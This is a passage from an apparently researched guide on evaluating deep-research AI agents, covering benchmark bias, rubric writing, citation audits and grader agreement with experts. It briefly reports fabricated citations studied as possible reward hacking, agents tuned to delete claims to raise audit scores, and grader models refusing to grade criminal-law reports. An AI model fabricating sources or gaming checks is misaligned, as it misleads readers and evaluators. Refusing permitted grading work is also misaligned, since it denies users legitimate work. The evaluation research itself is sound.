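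Other choices favour Perplexity. The tasks reflect what its own customers ask, and it presumably improves its product with those customers in mind. The researchers made the queries more specific by following patterns associated with successful results on Perplexity. In-house experts helped approve the rubrics. Perplexity also had a commercial reason to want a good result, because it released the benchmark alongside an upgrade to its agent (TestingCatalog, *perplexity launches advanced deep research for max users*, 2026). The instructions for the plain Claude models asked for an "Exact Answer" and a confidence level, which suits a quiz better than a report. That format may explain some of Perplexity's 10.7-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

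The combined size of these effects can't be calculated from the published results. Tests by other organisations are more informative, and Perplexity did badly on two of them. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, tested three products, and Perplexity came last with 56.6%, behind Gemini (67.7%) and OpenAI (66.4%). *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for nine products on financial questions. Perplexity came last again with 22.2%, while Gemini scored 53.3%. On DRACO's finance tasks, Perplexity had beaten Gemini by 71.0% to 49.4%.

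These reversals could have causes other than bias in DRACO. Sharma and colleagues tested an older version of Perplexity's agent, and its reports were about 1,800 words long, compared with 7,500 for Gemini's, which gave them less room to satisfy criteria. The FinResearchBench II queries are in Chinese and often concern Chinese shares. Still, the results differ enough that a buyer shouldn't treat DRACO's ranking as general. DRACO is good evidence that Perplexity's agent answers the kinds of questions its users ask.

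Other companies besides Perplexity have a stake in their own benchmarks. Luan and colleagues, who work at StepFun and FinStep, included an internal system in their comparison, and it scored 50.7%, between Gemini and ChatGPT. The LongCat team reports results on an in-house benchmark as well as three public ones.

Vendors also grade themselves on tests that others wrote. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that tracks published scores, listed Claude Mythos 5 first in June with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that evaluation itself, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. Anthropic also reported 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, but OpenRouter reported 58.8% for the same model with a Gemini grader. Perplexity's 70.5% also came from a Gemini grader, so comparing it with Mythos 5's 86.4% doesn't show that Mythos 5 is 16 points better.

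### Who writes the criteria

Sharma and colleagues kept language models out of writing the rubrics because they worried that people reviewing a model's draft would anchor on it and overlook what it left out. For each of 101 prompts, one person wrote the prompt and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The writers had strong science or engineering backgrounds and knew how to design tasks. They chose familiar subjects but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

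The weights in ResearchRubrics run from −5 to +5, and a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks a criterion as mandatory. The distinction is useful when a local system and a product have similar total scores, because one may have missed essential facts while the other missed only optional ones.

About 39% of the criteria are "implicit", meaning they cover things a well-informed reader would expect but the prompt doesn't ask for, such as the court fine in the Marrow Bay example. Implicit criteria contributed more failures than any other category, partly because there are so many of them.

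*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from articles published by experts. A language model extracted candidate criteria from each article and filtered them. People then cleaned up the list, and specialists revised it. This produced 9,430 yes-or-no criteria for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. In January 2026, even the strongest agents met fewer than half of the criteria. The top score has since risen to 56.1%, according to the leaderboard on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page. Under the rules on that page, agents may not consult the source article.

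Human effort per criterion varied widely. Li and colleagues report more than 400 hours of expert review, which works out to about two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion, although that includes writing the prompts.

Criteria drawn from an expert article have a factual basis that RACE's criteria lack, but they also make one author's choices the standard. If an article on Marrow Bay focused on engineering and left out the court case, the rubric would leave it out too. *RubricAtlas* (2026) reduces this problem by looking for the kinds of analysis that recur across many expert reports of the same type.

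Luan and colleagues tried using language models instead of people to write the criteria. The models read ten reports on each of 104 questions and proposed 14,450 criteria. Three graders from different companies then applied every criterion to all ten reports. Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 criteria on which the graders agreed for every report, then removed 1,087 that all the reports passed or all failed, leaving 2,600. Of those 1,087, 1,056 were too easy to be useful because every report met them.

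Removing those easy criteria didn't change the ranking of the products, but it widened the gap between first and last from 26 to 36 points. An evaluator should be more careful about removing criteria that every report failed. If neither the local system nor the product found Marrow Bay's court fine, the criterion doesn't help rank them, but it reveals a weakness in both. Because the models drew their criteria from the products' own reports, a fact that all ten products missed was unlikely to become a criterion.

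| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per task | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 100 | About 25 | The grader, for each task |
| DRACO | 100 | 39 | Experts, with help from a language model |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 26 | People only |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 71 | A language model working from expert articles, then experts |
| FinResearchBench II | 104 | 25 | Language models, filtered by three graders |
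| DRBench Pro | 144 | 306 | An automated pipeline working from Wikipedia |

More criteria give a developer a more precise list of what a report missed. Huang and colleagues' DRBench Pro can trace a failure to a single relationship between two topics. But a long list can also obscure the important points. DeepResearch Bench II counts every criterion equally, so an agent could miss an article's main conclusion and make up for it by including one minor figure. With 71 criteria per task, each criterion is worth less than 1.5 points.

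### Writing criteria that a grader can apply

An evaluator who compares a local system with a product will often need new tasks in their own field, and so new rubrics. Most bad criteria ask for several things at once, leave the grader to guess or go out of date:

| Weak criterion | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the opening date, builder and final cost | A report with two of the three has no clear verdict | Three separate criteria |
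| Discusses the cost in enough detail | Graders will disagree about "enough" | States that the final cost exceeded the approved budget by 110 to 120 million euros |
| Gives the correct capacity | The grader may not know the answer | Gives the design capacity as 120,000 cubic metres a day, or the equivalent in other units |
| Gives the plant's current output | The right answer changes every year | Gives the average output in 2024 as 70,000 to 72,000 cubic metres a day |

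**Each criterion should contain the correct answer.** DRACO's grader receives the report and one criterion at a time, with no sources to check. If the criterion doesn't contain the correct figure, the grader has to rely on its memory or accept the report's figure. The evaluator should also record the source and date of each answer so that someone can check it later.

**A rubric should count each fact only once.** A rubric with separate criteria for the budget, the final cost and the overspend will penalize one wrong number two or three times. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work tasks, requires its criteria to be self-contained and non-redundant. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed the top-level criteria for overlap.

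If a task asks for a recommendation, the rubric should allow more than one good answer rather than require the one its writer prefers. *LifeSearch* does this by checking whether the report compares the options in depth and meets the user's constraints.

**It's better to add a few short examples to the criteria than to have a model expand them.** Sharma and colleagues measured how well a grader's verdicts agreed with human ones, using F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. Agreement rose by 1 to 3 points when criteria included brief examples, such as the names of two relevant laws. It fell by about 20 points when a language model rewrote the criteria to add detail, for instance from 0.76 to 0.56 on Gemini's reports. The rewriting prompt aimed for about 100 words in a single sentence, so the drop may be due more to long, crowded criteria than to having a language model edit them.

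**Yes-or-no verdicts are preferable.** Sharma and colleagues also tried "partially satisfied" as a third option, worth half the weight. Agreement with people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. Some drop is inevitable with a third option, but the ranking of the three products didn't change, so the option added only disagreement. Splitting a compound criterion into separate yes-or-no criteria gives partial credit with less room for dispute.

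**Errors are easier to grade when the criterion describes something the report does.** "States that no court has penalised the operator" works as a negative criterion. "Fails to mention the court fine" is harder to grade, because the grader must answer "yes" when something is absent. DRACO's grading prompt also includes an instruction that mentioning an error as a warning doesn't count as making it. Without that instruction, a grader might penalise a report for writing "contrary to the operator's claims, a court did impose a fine".

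**Rubrics are best tested on both systems before they are finalized.** *LifeSearch* sensibly checks very low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightens tasks that are too easy. But an evaluator who revises a rubric after seeing only one system's reports will repeat the one-sidedness of DRACO's 90% rule. It is fairer to mix reports from both systems, hide which system wrote each one, and revise the rubric before computing any scores.

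### What a rubric can't see

Like a reference answer, a rubric can undervalue useful facts that its writers didn't list. For example, an agent might discover that Marrow Bay closed for four months in 2024 to replace its membranes, which would explain much of the gap between the plant's capacity and its output. If the rubric doesn't list the closure, the agent's report gets no credit for it and will score lower than a less informative report that includes one more listed fact.

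The opposite problem is that a report loses no points for a false statement that nobody foresaw. If a report includes an invented second court case, the grader will find no criterion that covers it. Negative criteria help only with mistakes that the rubric's writers predicted. The consulting benchmark makes some mistakes easier to predict by building "cognitive traps" into its tasks. An evaluator could do the same for Marrow Bay by asking why the plant came in under budget and penalizing any report that accepts the false premise.

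DRACO's rubrics have the same weakness. Their "factual accuracy" section averages 20.1 positive criteria per task and only 0.4 negative ones. Perplexity's 67.9% on factual accuracy therefore mostly measures the share of expected facts its reports got right, weighted by importance, not the share of their statements that were true. The score is much closer to recall than to precision, so padding a report can raise it.

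A report can also contradict itself without losing marks. If it gives the final cost as 425 million euros on one page and 398 million on another, the grader may find the first figure, mark the criterion MET and stop looking. Bad arguments can also go unpenalized. *RubricAtlas* checks whether a report contains the expected kinds of analysis, but does not score whether the arguments are valid because the rules for judging that need more testing.

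For these reasons, *DEER* (2025) combines a rubric for expert reports with a separate check of the claims in the whole report, including claims that no criterion mentions.

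## Checking claims and citations one by one

A claim audit works in the opposite direction from a rubric. It starts with the statements in the report and checks each one against evidence, so it can catch an invented court case that no criterion covers. Most audits have five steps:

1. Extract the separate factual claims from the report.
2. Pair each claim with the sources cited for it.
3. Fetch the text of those sources.
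4. Decide whether the text supports the claim.
5. Aggregate the verdicts into a score.

Language models usually extract the claims and citations and judge them. The evaluator's choices at each step can change the score of the same report.

### Extracting claims and pairing them with sources

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) warns that inaccurate or incomplete extracted claims compromise the fact-checking that follows. Suppose a report states that the Marrow Bay plant produced an average of 71,000 cubic metres a day in 2024. If the extractor drops "in 2024", the grader may compare the figure with another year's output and reject a correct statement.

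Scores also depend on how much text counts as one claim. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 computer-science questions from real users. Its grading prompt, which *AstaBench* (2025) reproduces, specifies one claim per sentence. If a sentence contains three facts and the source confirms two, the whole sentence counts as not fully supported. Splitting the sentence into three claims would instead give two successes and one failure. The one-per-sentence rule therefore penalises agents that write long sentences.

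Matching claims to citations is difficult because writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. Under the annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human checkers look for citations in earlier sentences and paragraphs and in the reference list. ScholarQA-CS2's grader allows consecutive sentences to share citations.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on model training, describes a two-pass audit. The grader first compares each claim with all the sources cited in the same paragraph. If those sources neither support nor contradict the claim, the grader checks whether it follows from claims that have already passed. For example, a report might cite the auditor for Marrow Bay's cost of 425 million euros and repeat the figure in its conclusion without a citation. The repetition should pass this audit, but a sentence-by-sentence audit would count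 it as unsupported.

The developer of a local agent can change its citation style to suit the audit, but the user of a commercial product may not be able to. Converting both systems' reports to one format first makes the comparison fairer. Du and colleagues did this for the search-enabled chatbots they tested by placing citation markers at the ends of the relevant sentences and adding a reference list.

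### Citation precision and citation recall

Hwang and colleagues use two measures:

- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that fully or partly support the claims they are attached to.
- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Here are five sentences from a Marrow Bay report:

| Claim | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the plant in March 2014 | Council minutes | Full |
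| It opened in June 2019 with a capacity of 120,000 cubic metres a day | A news article that gives the date but not the capacity | Partial |
| It cost 425 million euros | None | None |
| Its average output in 2024 was 71,000 cubic metres a day | None | None |
| A court fined the operator 2.4 million euros in 2021 | Court judgment | Full |

All three citations give at least partial support, so citation precision is 3/3, or 100%. Only two of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40%. A reader who saw only the precision score wouldn't know that the report gives no source for the plant's cost.

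An answer can also have high recall but low precision. Suppose an answer has five sentences and the agent cites the same five documents for each one. If each document fully supports a different sentence and no others, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives the extreme case of an answer that cites every page on the internet for every statement.

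That earlier paper uses a stricter rule, under which a partly supporting citation counts only if the claim's citations fully support the claim together and none does so alone. The news article would fail this test, and the precision of the report in the table would fall from 100% to 67%. Two evaluations of the same report can therefore produce "citation precision" scores that differ by 33 percentage points.

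### FACT: accuracy and quantity

Besides RACE, the scoring method that compares each report with a reference, Du and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench has a citation audit called FACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts pairs, each made up of a statement and the web address cited for it. If several statements with the same address express the same fact, it keeps one. A page reader fetches the page, and the model decides between "support" and "not support". FACT then calculates two numbers:

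- **Citation accuracy** = the share of pairs judged "support" in each task, averaged over all tasks. A task with no pairs scores zero.
- **Effective citations** = the number of supported pairs per task.

FACT ignores the two claims without citations, so the five-sentence report would have three claim-citation pairs. The news article doesn't confirm the capacity, so the report would probably have two effective citations and a citation accuracy of 67%.

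These are some of the results from April and May 2025:

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 | 28.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 88.4% | 4.8 | 35.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 48.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 47.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of the 16 systems and the lowest RACE score. An agent that cites only a few easy facts can have excellent accuracy and still be of little use on an information-dense question.

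Gemini's results work out to about 137 pairs per task, roughly 25 of them unsupported. Perplexity's work out to about 35, with 3 unsupported. Gemini's reader therefore got about 80 more supported statements, but also about 22 more bad citations. Whether that is better for the reader depends on whether they will check the citations.

Citing several sources for one fact can inflate the count of effective citations, because FACT removes duplicates only when they share a URL. For example, an agent that cites three news sites for the opening date, in three separate pairs, can get three effective citations.

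Du and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's on 100 pairs. The judgments matched on 96% of the pairs that people marked as supported and 92% of those they marked as unsupported. If a system's true accuracy is *p*, its measured accuracy will average 0.96*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*), or 0.08 + 0.88*p*. A true lead of 10 points would therefore be measured as 8.8 points, the size of Perplexity's lead over Gemini. These errors shrink a gap without reversing it, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for both systems.

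### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Marrow Bay example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The report cites a "2022 Compliance Review" that nobody published | Look for the source |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | The report cites the council's minutes for the court fine | Read the source |
| Supported claim that is false | The report cites the builder's press release for a final cost of 398 million euros | Compare independent sources |
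| Missing fact | The report never mentions the court fine | Compare the report with a list of required facts |

Citation precision, citation recall and FACT can detect only invented sources and sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit et al. (2026) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems they audited and that many statements lacked support.

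Unsupported numbers are often real values attributed to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numerical claims, 47 used a value that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The other six values were missing from the files. These labels are somewhat uncertain, since a blind relabelling of 20 claims matched the originals only 75% of the time, but every change was towards "wrong source". Web reports may have a different mix of errors. Even so, a checker shouldn't accept a citation just because the number appears somewhere on the page, since "71,000" could be the plant's output in another year.

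A false claim is harder to catch when the cited source supports it. The builder's press release gives a cost of 398 million euros, so the citation passes. The grader would have to find the regional auditor's figure and work out why the two differ. *RubricAtlas* checks factual accuracy, but its grader has no web access and can catch only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge.

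Claims without citations also need an independent search. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some benchmarks can't verify them reliably. *DEER* is an exception because it audits both cited and uncited claims.

People also find it hard to judge whether claims are true. In *DeepFact* (2026), unassisted PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of verifiable claims. After further rounds in which they audited evidence and revised the labels, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. This improvement suggests that an evaluator should have people review a proposed verdict and its evidence rather than label claims from scratch. *DeepFact* also reports 83.4% for its own automated verifier, 14.3 points above the best earlier deep-research checker. That figure may be somewhat inflated because the benchmark and the verifier were developed together.

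Checking the claims in a report can't reveal facts that the report omits. *DealsFlow* (2026) tested an agent that screens start-ups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers rated all 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found that 84.2% had full support and 93.3% had at least partial support. The reviewers also found nine material issues that the reports hadn't mentioned, and 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Huang and colleagues describe factuality and coverage as complementary questions. Measuring only factuality gives developers a reason to make their agents delete any claim that might fail, which improves the audit score but makes the report less informative.

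### How often the checker is wrong

An evaluator needs to know how often the checker accepts bad citations and how often it rejects good ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured both rates. The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 open models, using four prompts, and collected 40,840 citations. Invented sources were common because these were bare language models rather than deep-research agents.

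The checker first used a program to search for each citation in scholarly and legal databases and label it real, fabricated or unverifiable. A language model with web search then examined the 31,980 citations that the program hadn't confirmed. A real work cited with the wrong year counted as real, but a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated.

In a first test on 50 citations, the full checker agreed with human labels 96% of the time, compared with 46% for the database search alone. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a checker that called everything real would have scored 88%, only four citations short of the full checker.

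Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations without seeing the checker's evidence, from a sample chosen to contain more fabrications. Weighted to reflect the full collection, the checker's accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. It caught 57 of the 73 fabricated citations and missed 16, an error rate of 22%. In the other direction, about 22% of its "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. The errors varied by stage:

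| Verdict | Correct |
|---|---|
| The databases confirmed the citation, and the model did not examine it | 12 of 20 |
| The model overruled the databases and called the citation real | 43 of 45 |
| The model called the citation fabricated | 48 of 60 |

The least reliable verdicts were the database matches that the study had accepted without review. Naboulsi had the model recheck 6,852 of them. For models trained to follow instructions, this raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 57% to 74% under the prompt that asked for sources, but only from 32% to 34% under the neutral prompt. The original checker had missed far more fabrications in one condition than in the other, and the same could happen when an evaluator compares two agents.

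The validation is limited because the study's author alone supplied all the human labels. The checker also never flagged a real source as failing to support the claim it was cited for, which seems implausible across so many citations. The error rates are therefore evidence of how well the checker detects invented sources, and they shouldn't be applied to a checker that judges whether sources support claims.

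### How an audit can favour one system

A model may be unable to check a citation because the page won't open. In Naboulsi's recheck, the model couldn't reach a verdict on 188 of the 6,852 citations, and refused access came up in its reasoning for at least 45 of those. The share without a verdict was higher for medical citations (3.6%) than for other academic ones (2.2%). Reports that cite many commercial websites could be harder to check, since anti-bot defences blocked about 8% of an agent's steps in the BrowseComp runs that Yu and colleagues studied.

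FACT has only two verdicts, "support" and "not support", and neither covers a source that could not be checked. If the page reader gets a login screen instead of an article, the grader will probably return "not support". A commercial product with licensed access to journals could then lose marks for its best sources. A page that has changed since the agent read it causes the same problem.

If a cited page won't open, an evaluator can mark the citation "unverifiable" and calculate accuracy with and without such citations. Suppose a report has 40 citations, of which 30 support their claims, 4 don't, and 6 lead to pages that won't open. Accuracy is 30/34, or 88%, without the blocked pages and 30/40, or 75%, if they count as failures. If the local system beats the product under one rule and loses under the other, the evaluator can't tell from the audit which cites better. Saving the pages reduces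 this uncertainty. A local agent can store the text it read, while for a product the evaluator should fetch the cited pages as soon as the report arrives.

ScholarQA-CS2 judges whether citations support claims by using excerpts that the tested system supplies. If the system supplies only a source's title, the citation gets half credit when the title looks relevant. A system that cites perfectly but returns only titles would therefore get about 50% on both citation measures. This would lower its overall score, which is the average of four measures, by about 25 points. But half credit is generous for an agent that cites a promising title without having read the paper. Excerpts also need checking against the sources, because the quotation alone doesn't show whether the agent copied it accurately or left out a qualification on the next line.

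A system can score high on precision with few citations, so evaluations should always report precision alongside recall and the number of supported claims. Counting citations without checking them is worse than reporting precision alone. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number of citations and the plausibility of author names. It ranked the instruction-trained models' answers above the base models' 86% of the time, almost entirely because those answers had more citations.

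A checking model's verdicts can drift during an audit. The model in Naboulsi's study judged 37% of the first 16,500 citations to be fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest. The mix of citations hardly changed, so the rise probably came from the checker. If an evaluator had audited all of one agent's reports before the other's, that drift could have looked like a difference in quality between the agents. Checking the two agents' claims in random order prevents this, and rechecking some early claims at the end shows whether the verdicts have changed.

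Auditing every claim is expensive, so an evaluator with a small budget may have to check only a sample. In the expert study of ScholarQA-CS2, people checked five to eight central claims per report. In *CompareDR* (2026), the grader first scores the report against a rubric and can then request one narrow fact-check per criterion, but only if the result could materially change that score. This focuses checking on claims that could affect the ranking, but false statements unrelated to any criterion go unchecked. Checking a random sample of claims from each report, in addition to the central ones, gives the evaluator some chance of finding them.

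## How far model graders agree with human experts

Rubrics and claim audits both rely on a grader's verdicts, so researchers need to check the grader. They usually ask experts to judge the same reports and count how often the grader agrees with them. But experts often disagree about which of two reports is better, so they are an imperfect standard.

### Experts disagree with each other

In March 2026, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the grader behind ScholarQA-CS2, which scores computer-science reports on relevance, coverage and citations. They hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, at an average of $31 an hour. For each question, an expert read a set of reports from three of six systems, which included OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed.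 Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each of the 200 sets, so the ranking took more than 300 hours in total.

Each ranking gives three pairwise comparisons, for 600 in total. The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of them. There are three possible verdicts (the first report is better, the second is better, or they tie), so random guessing would match about a third of the time.

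Ties explain much of the disagreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one expert called a tie. That can't be right, because half credit for every mismatch would raise agreement from 55% to only 77.5%. They may have given full credit instead. If so, the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and only one expert called a tie on about 28%.

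Experts also value different things. One expert's rankings followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on relevance and on whether the citations supported the claims. On Marrow Bay, an engineer might prefer the report that explains the plant's low output, and a lawyer might prefer the one that covers the court case.

The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. Three other studies found that graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *DeepSurvey* (2026) tested a grader on machine-written literature surveys. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 paid participants with relevant degrees compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) had three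 biomedical experts check whether answers stated particular facts.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Which report is better, or a tie | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Which report is better | 58% | 68% |
| *DeepSurvey* | Quality of literature surveys | Kappa 0.70 | Kappa 0.65 |
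| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Whether an answer states, contradicts or omits a fact | Kappa 0.48 | Kappa 0.59 |

In two of these studies, the grader agreed with people more often than the people agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge. If each expert independently picks the panel's consensus choice 80% of the time and the other report 20%, two experts will agree on 68% of pairs of reports (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A grader that always picks the consensus choice will agree with each expert on 80%. If no expert on the panel looks up the court judgment, both the consensus and a grader that matches it can be wrong about Marrow Bay's fine.

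### Why a grader can rank systems well but misjudge reports

Hwang and colleagues also compared the grader's rankings with the experts' using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau-b was 0.40 for the six systems' average scores and 0.25 for individual reports. When they counted only the cases on which the experts agreed, the figures rose to 0.60 and 0.36.

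A grader's average over many questions is more reliable than its verdict on a single question because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose system A writes the better report on every question, but the grader has only a 60% chance of picking A on each one. If its errors are independent, the grader has about a 97% chance of picking A on more than half of 100 questions.

Errors that consistently favour one system don't cancel out. If the grader marks down some feature of A's reports and so picks them only 40% of the time, 100 questions will almost certainly produce the wrong winner. Something similar seems to have happened with Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second of the six systems and the experts ranked fifth. Excluding Elicit raised the system-level tau-b from 0.40 to 0.70.

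Hwang and colleagues suspect that their formatting was partly to blame. They converted all the reports to one format to hide which system wrote them, which may have made Elicit's reports harder for people to read. A common format is still useful for a fair comparison, but evaluators should read a few converted reports from each system before grading.

Agreement also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. The grader matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs when comparing the systems that the experts ranked highest and lowest, but on only 43.4% when comparing the top two. A grader that has done well on systems of very different quality may therefore be unreliable when a local system is almost as good as a commercial product.

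Human rankings also become more stable with more votes. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 votes on AI-generated research ideas from 105 experts. Across 200 recalculations, each using a random half of the annotators, the ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.98 on average. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few people's tastes, though it doesn't prove that it is right.

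Using a different model as the grader may not improve agreement with experts much. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Asking about one quality at a time

The grader's separate scores for relevance, coverage and citations matched the experts' overall preferences even less often than its total score did. This could mean that the grader measures these qualities badly, or that the experts' preferences depend on other things. To find out, Hwang and colleagues had experts flag irrelevant passages, rate coverage on a five-point scale and check the citations for a few central claims. With these extra tasks, reviewing three reports took 90 minutes.

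They did this with two levels of expertise. "Near-experts" chose questions in or near their own fields. "Deep experts" wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their research. This table shows how often the grader's scores agreed with each group:

| Grader's score | Near-experts' overall preference | Near-experts' rating of the same quality | Deep experts' overall preference | Deep experts' rating of the same quality |
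|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Agreement between model-graded coverage scores and expert judgments more than doubled when the experts rated coverage itself rather than which report they preferred. To check whether a grader measures coverage well, evaluators should therefore ask experts about coverage.

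The grader's total score matched the near-experts' preferences about 8 percentage points more often than the deep experts'. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a grader judges more like a well-informed generalist than a specialist. That is plausible, but the two groups judged only 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also judged answers to different questions, and another system replaced Elicit in the deep-expert round.

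A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. Experts reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the grader about relevance, and they saw the grader's reasoning when there was any. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the grader's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. A grader may more easily persuade people who know less about a topic, even when the grader is wrong.

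Another follow-up tested the citation scores by having 15 researchers check 80 claims against the excerpts cited for them. The grader agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader had marked a claim as fully supported when the researcher hadn't. Its estimate of the share of the 80 claims with full support would therefore be about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. If the grader were equally lenient with all systems, their ranking wouldn't change much, but every system's citation scores would be too high.

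Agreement is much higher when each question is narrow. Asking whether a report gives a plant's final cost as 425 million euros leaves much less room for taste than asking which of two reports is better. For DRBench Pro, the benchmark with hidden rubrics built from Wikipedia, Huang and colleagues compared three graders with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 single-criterion verdicts. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.893 on yes-or-no verdicts (an F1 averaged over both verdicts) and 0.806 when "partially satisfied" was a third option. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the third option lowered the score from 0.865 to 0.630.

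Agreement with experts also depends on the formula that combines the verdicts on individual criteria. Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. Counting satisfied criteria gave a rank correlation of 0.60 with their overall ratings. Huang and colleagues' formula, which also accounts for how the facts relate to each other, gave 0.83 from the same verdicts.

### Long reports, with and without a rubric

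LongJudgeBench (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) tests graders on 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets. The outputs being judged average over 9,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of graders. Across eight grader configurations and different kinds of help, accuracy averaged 0.56. Qwen3-Max with reference answers had the highest average, 0.67.

Two of the datasets contain deep-research reports. The first has 200 Chinese reports from Du and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench. Three experts scored these reports on the same four dimensions that RACE uses. GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better 47% of the time when it had only the task and the report, and 71% of the time with a rubric. With a rubric, all eight configurations agreed with the experts between 69% and 72% of the time, so choosing the strongest model made little difference.

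Part of this gain comes from how Chen and colleagues count ties. The grader scores each report separately, and a program compares the scores. When the grader gives two reports the same score, the program counts that as correct only if the experts' scores also tie exactly. For example, if the experts' average scores for two reports are 81 and 79 and the grader gives both 8 out of 10, the program counts the grader as wrong.

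A grader that gives many ties can therefore score below 50% without being worse than a coin toss. If it ties on 30 of 100 pairs and gets 47 of the other 70 right, its accuracy is 47%, but it is right on 67% of the pairs it scores differently. With the basic prompt, the grader gives a single score from 0 to 10, which makes ties likely. With a rubric, it gives several scores that combine into a more precise total.

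Tau-b adjusts for ties, so it helps show how much of the gain in accuracy reflects better ordering of the reports. With a rubric, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.69, but its tau-b rose only from 0.23 to 0.28, so most of its accuracy gain probably came from breaking ties. GPT-5.2's tau-b rose from 0.19 to 0.30, which suggests that the rubric also helped it order the reports.

The second dataset, RealDeepResearch, was much harder for graders. Chen and colleagues built it from 640 Chinese and English reports, with their original tables, figures and layout. Two annotators scored each report on structure, presentation and bias, and a third stepped in when they disagreed strongly. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 0.36 without a rubric and 0.44 with one. The best result from any grader was 0.57.

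Chen and colleagues suggest that realistic layouts and the mix of languages made grading harder. Another reason may be that the reports are close in quality, since each task has 16 reports from only four models. The human scores also largely concern the reports' organisation and presentation, so the first dataset is a better guide to whether graders can recognise thorough research.

Rubrics don't always help. On scientific surveys, a rubric lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on content from 0.33 to 0.20.

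Some graders returned no verdict. Long reports combined with references and rubrics sometimes exceeded the model's input limit, and some models' safety policies led them to refuse to grade reports, mainly on questions about criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted both as wrong answers, which is reasonable for measuring how useful a grader is. Evaluators should still report these failures separately, because they can send a missing verdict to another grader or a person but may never notice a wrong one.

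Long reports can get high scores from a model grader without answering the question. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software thoroughly but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

### When the answer key also came from models

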